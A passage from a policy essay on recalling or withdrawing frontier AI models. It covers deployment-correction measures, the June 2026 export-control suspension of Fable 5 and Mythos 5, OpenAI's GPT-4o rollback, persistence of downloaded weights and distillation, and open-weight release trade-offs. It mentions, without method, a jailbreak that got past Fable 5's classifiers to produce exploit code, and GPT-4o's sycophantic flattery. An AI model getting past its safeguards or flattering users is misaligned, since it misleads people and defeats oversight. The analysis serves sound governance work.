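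The speed of payment may matter as much as who pays in the end. During the Change outage, the federal Medicare programme advanced more than $3.2 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers, and UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion, all repayable. A health service could do something similar on a small scale by paying each affected practice a fixed sum, say £2,000, within two weeks of an order. It could then recover the money from the supplier if an investigation found the product at fault. Practices would only have to confirm that they had used the tool and had stopped. Their claims would also give the health service a list of users, which it should have had from the start.

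## Rolling back a frontier model: the June 2026 suspension and other cases

The surgery in Surrey could also lose its scribe, or find it subtly changed, if the developer of the underlying frontier model (one of the most capable available) withdrew or altered it. Such a decision can affect every product that depends on the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that developers should prepare for this before they release a model, because tests before release will miss some dangers and users may later find ways to make the model more capable than it was when tested.

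### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues took most of their measures from earlier work on models that pose extreme risks, and their procedure from the way computer security teams handle incidents. They mostly discuss preparation for the list as a whole, so the last column below applies their advice to each measure.

| Measure | Example | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
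| Restrict users | Block a group, or admit only an approved list | Reliable records of who the users are |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | A list of essential customers to exempt |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers | Tested filters and a count of false alarms |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Knowledge of what customers do with the model |
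| Shut down | Take the model off the market | Fallbacks for customers, and someone with authority to act |

In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests customers can make to its AI model each hour. This makes automated agents built on the model far more useful, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as essential, such as emergency services. Without a list of approved customers, it would have to either restrict emergency services too or leave the attackers' higher limit in place.

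In another scenario, a model starts giving strange answers in the middle of the night. By 5 am the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader shuts the model down anyway, because the company's written plan allows it.

O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to allow for these measures. Many business customers pay for a guaranteed level of service, and a developer that owes them compensation for every hour offline will be tempted to restore a dangerous model too soon. The developer should agree in advance on a fallback with customers whose failure could endanger people, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

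The developer would then notify those customers first. This would work for a company that makes a mental health app, but a surgery that uses an AI scribe would get priority only if the scribe's vendor had told the developer that clinics depended on the product.

Developers' own safety frameworks have concentrated on what a model needs before release, as the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more explicit about withdrawal. Under that policy, the company would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if interim measures could not make it safe enough. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, but largely leaves the choice of response to them.

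Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes more specific commitments about "jailbreaks", ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The company will start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Although the announcement followed an episode in which Anthropic had to take a model offline, it sets no threshold for doing so and promises customers no fallback if it happens again.

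### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Businesses could also get Fable 5 through cloud platforms, including Amazon's, which advertised it for finance, law and other professional work (AWS, 2026).

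Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

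At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running.

The government had ordered a restriction on users, the first measure in the table, but without reliable records Anthropic could only carry out the last measure. The surgery in Surrey would have lost access either way, since almost everyone there is a foreign national under American law. But an American clinic would have lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish its staff from foreign nationals. Even a developer that checks its direct customers would have to rely on vendors for users' nationalities,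 and the vendors would have to ask the clinics.

The ban on Anthropic's foreign staff could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. For Mythos 5, the Commerce Department exempted the foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" in a second letter on 26 June (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Mythos 5 could return first because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

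The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms, under which Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

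Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that anything the model still reveals is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure covers single attempts using one technique. With a 1% chance of success each time, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once, although Anthropic might notice and close the account. The classifier also interrupts harmless work more often, especially routine programming, but Anthropic has not said how much more often. If users sent a million harmless programming requests a day and the share wrongly blocked rose from 1% to 2%, the classifier would interrupt 10,000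 more requests a day.

### Arguments over the order

The government did not publish its evidence. The fullest account of its position comes from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, whose statements Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

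In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

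Anthropic says it got only a verbal account of the fault, while Sacks says it refused to fix it. Both claims can be true, since Anthropic may have refused because it found the evidence unconvincing, although Krikorian concludes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot. The more important disagreement is over how dangerous the jailbreak was. The public evidence on that comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a flagship product to defend and had just filed to sell shares.

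Anthropic's evidence is still fairly specific. It named the older models on which it had reproduced the results. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why a worldwide ban was necessary. But this is Anthropic's account of their view, and the department may have had intelligence about foreign users that it could not reveal.

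The order had supporters outside the administration. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with it and called the models' reach into government and financial systems very concerning, according to the law firm Steptoe. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as though it were a weapon. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting Europe off.

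More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that they took useful tools away from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, organised the letter. The controls also interrupted safety research, because the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Other critics suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them more reason to think so when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

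Rasser, who thinks the government needs a law and a proper review body, proposes a range of responses between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The developer would repair the safeguard and monitor use after a narrow jailbreak, and also restrict access after a more serious one. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, which would follow a review of up to 72 hours. Under this proposal, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier if the company's description of the jailbreak was right, though the government might still have shut the model down for a time if Sacks's description was right.

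An early compromise may also have been possible. The Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, but on 15 June the two sides still disagreed about whether the jailbreak was a valid concern. The dispute ended two weeks later with a new classifier, a much milder measure than the shutdown. The government's supporters could reasonably argue that Anthropic might not have built the classifier so quickly if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

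### An export licence for a model that stays at home

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

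American export law also covers releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country, which are known as "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. This is why the order depended on nationality as well as location.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers exports that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for barring a doctor in Surrey.

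A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. The doctor sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model stays on the developer's or cloud platform's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

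The government has some plausible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone develop a tool for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. The department could also argue that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

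A customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours, long before a court could decide whether the order was lawful, so even a successful lawsuit would have come too late to prevent the interruption for users.

### How the change reaches a clinic or school

What staff at a small organisation notice depends on how the companies between them and the developer respond.

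| What happens upstream | What staff see | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model disappears and the vendor has no substitute | An error | They cannot tell a safety order from a temporary fault |
| The vendor switches to another model | Often nothing | Nobody checks the new model on their kind of work |
| The developer adds a restriction | Some refusals, or different answers | They assume they have made a mistake and try another way |

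Visitors to Anthropic's website in June saw a note that Fable 5 was unavailable, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Software that requested Fable 5 by name got an error. On 12 June GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, and told customers that other Claude models still worked. The notice was clear, but a school that got its software from one of GitHub's customers would have had no reason to read it.

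Staff cannot tell from an error what has gone wrong. On 16 July, after Fable 5 had returned, a fault at a supplier made some Copilot requests fail for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of almost 31%. A receptionist who saw one of these errors would sensibly try again later, but after a safety order they should stop trying and find out whether earlier work needs checking.

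Some vendors kept their customers from noticing the June interruption. Cosmic sells software for managing website content, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* says the company moved every customer's automated tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as soon as the order arrived, with no downtime. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but the tasks stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless the customer changed a setting.

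Cosmic's approach was probably right for website content, where a short interruption does more harm than a slight change in style. It is riskier for clinical notes, because the new model may leave out drug allergies that the old one included. A vendor can check for such omissions by running the new model on recorded test consultations, but it needs a lot of recordings. Even if it finds no omissions in 300 consultations that mention an allergy, the true omission rate could be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, six doctors who each recorded 25 such consultations a day would average one or two faulty notes a day between them.

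A new model can also change how patients' data is handled. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, so that it can investigate jailbreaks. GitHub told its users that the other Claude models it offers did not have this requirement. A vendor that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 could therefore make a surgery's privacy assessment wrong without changing anything on the doctor's screen.

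Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that most companies have no automatic way to switch to another provider's model, and that those that do have rarely tested the result of switching. He thought it lucky that Fable 5 had been on sale only briefly, because few companies had built anything important on it. If the government had shut down Opus 4.8, he said, company systems would have failed widely. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits earlier cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on Tay or Meta's Galactica.

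There seems to be no published evidence of how the June suspension affected clinics, schools or charities. The nearest case is Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case management software for lawyers and sued the US over the suspension. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking an injunction has good reason to describe its losses this way. The complaint also concerns Legion's own development team, so it is not evidence that any law firm lost a service.

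The lack of reports may mean that little happened. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and most of the tools that small organisations relied on were built on older models that kept running. But small organisations rarely publish accounts of software failures, and those whose vendor switched models silently would have had nothing to report. The June case is good evidence that a developer can take a hosted model offline within hours, but it offers little evidence of how small users would be affected if the model had been in use for a year.

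After the suspension, lawyers advised businesses not to depend on one model. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, recommends considering several but admits that this could be costly and inefficient. A surgery cannot arrange this alone, because its vendor chooses the model. It can ask the vendor which model would replace the current one, whether anyone has tested the replacement on consultations, and whether the vendor would tell the surgery about the change. A health service could ask once on behalf of every practice and publish the answers.

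### OpenAI's reversals over GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn and restored models without a government order. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which OpenAI later acknowledged could be dangerous for people with mental health problems or considering something risky. On the night of 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

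This was a rollback in the strict sense, and it was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled all the servers. Noticing the fault was harder, because the update had done well in automated tests and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery. A surgery could make the same mistake if it judged a new model by asking whether the doctors liked it.

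The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a school that kept a careful list of its AI tools would have recorded "GPT-4o" before, during and after the faulty update. Without the dates as well, the school could not have used the list to tell which pupils' conversations were affected.

OpenAI met much more resistance when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and several other models. Some users had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its conversational style. After many complaints, OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface throughout.

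On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, that would be 400,000 people.

Many users had noticed and mocked the fault that the April rollback removed, but in August users lost something they valued and saw no fault that justified it. An authority that withdraws a model for a hidden danger should expect a response more like August's, and a developer under commercial pressure may give way as quickly as in August. The authority should therefore explain the danger publicly as far as it safely can. The Commerce Department stayed silent in June, and Anthropic's account of the jailbreak went almost unopposed as a result.

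### Notice of planned removals

Most models are withdrawn through planned retirement rather than in an emergency. A developer's notice period, such as Anthropic's 60 days, gives vendors time to choose and test a replacement. But a platform that offers many developers' models can follow its own schedule and drop a model before the developer retires it.

GitHub announced on 18 June 2026 that it would remove a fast version of Opus 4.6 from Copilot on 29 June (GitHub, *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)*, 2026). It gave longer notice on 31 July, when it listed six models for removal on 1 September (GitHub, 2026).

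| Change | Notice to users |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | None |
| Fast version of Opus 4.6 removed from Copilot, June 2026 | 11 days |
| GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Six models removed from Copilot, September 2026 | 32 days |
| Anthropic's minimum for retiring a publicly released model | 60 days |

Eleven days is short even for a company with its own engineers. It may be enough time to change a model's name in the settings, but a vendor of clinical software would also have to test the replacement, revise its safety documents and tell its customers. Each practice would then have to redo its own safety case, which it couldn't start until the vendor had finished.

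Replacements are not always close equivalents. GitHub suggested replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's range of faster and cheaper models. A newer Flash model may well beat an older Pro model on general tests and still do worse at a particular task, so the vendor has to test it on that task.

Like OpenAI's shutdown dates, GitHub's removal dates can have exceptions. GitHub let individual customers on annual plans keep Sonnet 4.6 after removing it for others.

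Even a suggested replacement may need someone to approve it. GitHub warned that administrators of its enterprise service might have to enable the new model in their settings before staff could use it. If the person with the administrator's password had left the organisation, staff would lose the old model on the announced date without getting access to the new one.

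## What a rollback cannot reach, and whether that should limit release

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o quickly because it controlled every server, but a developer cannot roll back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Even when a developer hosts the only copy, withdrawing it does not remove everything that came from it, including work that people did with the model and other models trained on its answers.

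### Copies that people have downloaded

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted the files a few hours later because the researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In July 2026, more than two years later, one copy, on the page *WizardLM 2 8x22B* by the user alpindale, had 9,808 monthly downloads. Repeat and automated downloads inflate such counts, but people were clearly still using the model. The page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows anyone to share the files, so Microsoft would probably have struggled to force the copy's removal legally.

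Platforms can find exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that is always the same for identical files. The company RunwayML took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022. ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* then directed readers to a copy with the same hash as the original, which a platform could block automatically. But the archive also offers the model in a more compact number format, which has a different hash although it is essentially the same model.

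Removal still makes a model harder to get. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users had made sexual images without consent with many of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, the main platform for open models. So perhaps nine in ten had not reappeared there, although the count probably missed some because the new uploads had generic names. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that platform removals significantly hinder many casual malicious users but do not stop motivated ones. Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of withdrawn models to measure how long copies last.

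An authority's chances of stopping an open model depend partly on the model's size. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), a study of which models researchers use, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) made up 44% of mentions of open models of known size. A model that small runs on a good desktop computer, where only the computer's owner can delete it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was described as the world's largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. Few clinics could run it themselves, so most would use it through a hosting company, which an authority could order to stop offering it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published models can work, but only at the right chokepoints.

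### Models built from a withdrawn model

A vendor can make a scribe by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on examples such as medical letters. If the original developer later withdraws its model because of a fault, the vendor's version may have the same fault but a different name. Such reuse is common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models fine-tuned from another model, and 16% to models given further general training. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that other users had repackaged each of 3,471 modified models 2.4 times on average, so removing one page leaves the other copies available.

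A withdrawal order would therefore have to cover derived models, and someone would have to find them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a proposal for a searchable atlas of public models that could help detect which models were derived from others. The atlas would not show a private version inside a vendor's product.

People can also build on a hosted model without its files by training another model on its answers (known as distillation). *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) reported the accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. Fable 5 had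 been on general sale for about three weeks in total when K3 appeared, so any copying from the public version must have been quick.

If the accusation is true, K3 would keep whatever it learned from Fable even if Anthropic deleted Fable. K3 might not have the same faults, because distillation copies behaviour imperfectly, so an authority would have to test it separately. A developer can hinder distillation while it hosts a model. When a request looked like distillation, for example, Fable 5 at first passed it to an older model without telling the user. But a developer cannot take back answers that people have already collected.

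### Work that nobody can check again

The work a model has produced, such as clinical notes or pupils' marks, remains after the model is withdrawn, but it is harder to check because nobody can run the same input through the model again.

Scientists already have this problem. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency* found 14,723 papers that relied on at least one deprecated model from a major provider as of June 2026. Most of these models still worked for existing customers, but 7,067 papers used at least one that the provider had shut down. For 1,348 papers, about 7% of those that used major providers' closed models, every such model had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

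A surgery would face the same difficulty in finding out whether the scribe or the doctor left out an allergy. An authority could require the developer to keep a withdrawn version on a restricted server for investigators. With open weights, the investigators could keep a copy themselves.

### The same ability in rival models

After the June 2026 order, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. Kimi K2.7 has open weights, so no order to a developer could have removed the ability from copies already in circulation.

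This finding comes from the company under the order and supports its case. Some outside experts agreed with it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that signatories of the open letter against the order thought the problem existed in other leading models too. SC Media quotes the letter's view that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who signed the letter, described the bypass in detail to Fortune (2026), and by her account it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities. But the signatories were campaigning against the order, and no independent testers have published a repeat of Anthropic's comparison.

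The finding that other models could reproduce the behaviour in Amazon's report also does not mean they could replace Mythos 5 for a skilled attacker who got past all of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

An authority can extend an order to rival developers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the US government also held back the public release of OpenAI's latest model in June. The government had no similar power over foreign developers. On 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline, the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

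Before withdrawing a model, an authority should therefore ask what it adds to those already available. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes this question, and gives a jailbreak a low score for "capability gain" if weaker, widely available tools can do the same thing.

### Should developers release only what they can recall?

Because so much survives a withdrawal, some people want to restrict how developers release their most capable models in the first place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep open weights for less capable models but not for the top tier. The case for such a rule has four premises:

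1. Some serious hazards appear only after release.
2. Nobody can undo some forms of release.
3. Testing before release cannot rule these hazards out.
4. Keeping control of a model costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four are true, developers should release models above some level of capability only in forms that somebody can recall.

**Hazards after release.** Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, and the company had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within three days. But the bypass was minor by Anthropic's account, and the company had known about the model's dangerous abilities for months. The events of June show that safeguards can fail after release, but they are not an example of a serious new hazard appearing.

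The premise is easier to defend for open weights because other people can fine-tune the model for a new purpose, combine it with other models, remove its safeguards or connect it to tools that act on their own. The developer cannot test every combination in advance. Nobody knows how often such changes create a serious hazard, but the premise holds if some of them do.

**Some releases cannot be undone.** This premise has the best evidence, including the copies of WizardLM 2. The objection is that a copy matters less as it ages, because better models replace it and defenders learn to cope with it. That is true of a model that writes offensive text, but it is less reassuring if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, since one determined person with an old copy might be enough.

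Hosted release is not completely reversible either, as the accusation about Kimi K3 illustrates. But it is much more reversible, because the developer can at least stop new use.

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Tests also miss rare failures. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, 10 million similar conversations a day would produce 3,000 dangerous answers.

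Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that nobody can withdraw published weights, but in a July 2026 post for Anthropic he opposed a ban on publishing them. He called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks this testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous. OpenAI did similar testing before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well, so publishing it added little to what people could already download.

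Such tests can justify publishing a model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous, or no stronger than its open rivals, but they are less reassuring about a model that is ahead of the rest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that evaluators of an open model have to assume attackers will remove its safeguards, so the standard for approving it may be prohibitively high. They want the Commerce Department's testing centre to develop evaluations for open models now, because without them officials may see a ban as their only choice.

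**The drawbacks of control.** This is the weakest premise, because open weights protect users from their suppliers. In July 2026 an attacker using an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained malicious commands, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The team instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports. A charity with a local copy of a model could likewise keep working if a government cut off its usual supplier, though it would need someone able to run the copy.

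A recall also achieves little if people can switch to an equally capable model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. The paper predicts an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and favours putting the effort into repairing vulnerable software instead.

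Even a few months' delay can be valuable. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, and defenders such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. But the value of a delay depends on the hazard. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign would take years. A nine-month delay would help much less in that case, unless governments had started preparing earlier.

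The effect of rival models on the decision can be written as a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a serious hazard appears after release, and *H* the harm it would do if nobody could recall the model. Let *r* be the share of that harm a recall would prevent, and *C* the cost of keeping control, including what users lose. Keeping control is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

In this invented example, *p* is 2%, *H* is £5 billion and *C* is £30 million.

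| Best open rival | *r* | Expected harm prevented | Is control worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 60% | £60 million | Yes |
| Six months behind | 20% | £20 million | No |
| Equally capable | 2% | £2 million | No |

The break-even point is an *r* of 30%. If the possible harm were £50 billion, control would also be worthwhile with a rival six months behind, but still not with a rival that was level. People who disagree about open weights often disagree about *H*, which nobody can measure well. Commercial interests also complicate the debate. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to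 closed ones.

The cost *C* also includes power over users, which is hard to express in pounds. The Stimson Center objects that restricting access lets a few companies and officials decide who can use AI and what answers they get. Its example is Fable 5's hidden treatment of suspected distillation, which Anthropic made visible on 11 June after researchers complained. A model could stay recallable without a single gatekeeper if several companies hosted it under contracts that obliged them to stop on a valid order, but somebody would still have the power to cut users off.

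Governments can abuse the power to order recalls. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that there are "few if any constraints" on how far the state can intervene in companies. A good recall law would help American companies, which could challenge an order in court. It would do less for the surgery in Surrey, which has no say in American politics and might lose its scribe over a dispute unrelated to England. A copy that nobody can switch off would protect the surgery better than any American statute.

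The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than a general preference for closed models. It is persuasive for a model with a clear lead in an ability that could kill many people, and only while that lead lasts, but not for the small open models that a clinic could run on its own computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. These tiers could include a limit on release that expires as rivals catch up.

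### Measures between closed and open release

Several measures would make a recall easier without permanently withholding weights.

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more as evidence accumulates, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This gives defenders a head start and reveals common faults while few people are exposed to them. The early stages will still miss some rare faults. If a fault appears in one organisation in 1,000 during the first month, a month-long trial with 50 organisations has only a 5% chance of encountering it. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 organisations.

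An authority could also limit how many organisations may use a tool until the vendor has successfully rehearsed a recall. In the invented example of a scribe used by 5,000 organisations, an imperfect switch-off held exposure over 30 days to 12,250 organisation-days. With a cap of 500 organisations, exposure over the same period could not exceed 15,000 organisation-days, even if all 500 ignored the order. The cap would make the other 4,500 wait for a useful tool, so the authority should raise it as soon as the vendor passes the rehearsal.

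In a recall drill, the vendor would switch the tool off for an hour in 100 randomly chosen practices. It would record how many lost access, how long that took and whether staff understood the message on their screens. A drill could reveal a forgotten key or a reseller missing from the list, which a written plan would not. Doctors would lose little time. If a scribe saves each of six doctors 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, the drill would take up about 15 minutes of doctors' time per practice, or 25 hours across all 100. The vendor should warn practices beforehand and leave out any that could not safely manage without the tool.

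Requiring a fallback model would reduce the harm the interruption causes. The vendor would have to name a substitute, test it on the same work and practise switching to it. The substitute should come from a different developer, in case an order covers all of the first developer's models. An older open-weight model would suit many small organisations, because a vendor could run it without any developer's permission.

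Developers could also host a model first, watch for problems and publish the weights later if none appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and planned to publish its weights within about two weeks. That is long enough to notice an obvious fault but probably too short to learn how people misuse a model. A six-month delay would reveal more and give defenders more time to prepare. It would not reveal hazards that arise only when people modify the weights, so the developer would also have to give the files to a few trusted researchers and ask them to try modifying the model.

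A long delay would leave small organisations dependent on the developer in the meantime, and it would have limited effect if only one country required it. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese companies have kept publishing capable models, but he thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. If Chinese developers continued to publish without delay, an American rule would delay the hazard only when the American model was well ahead of theirs.
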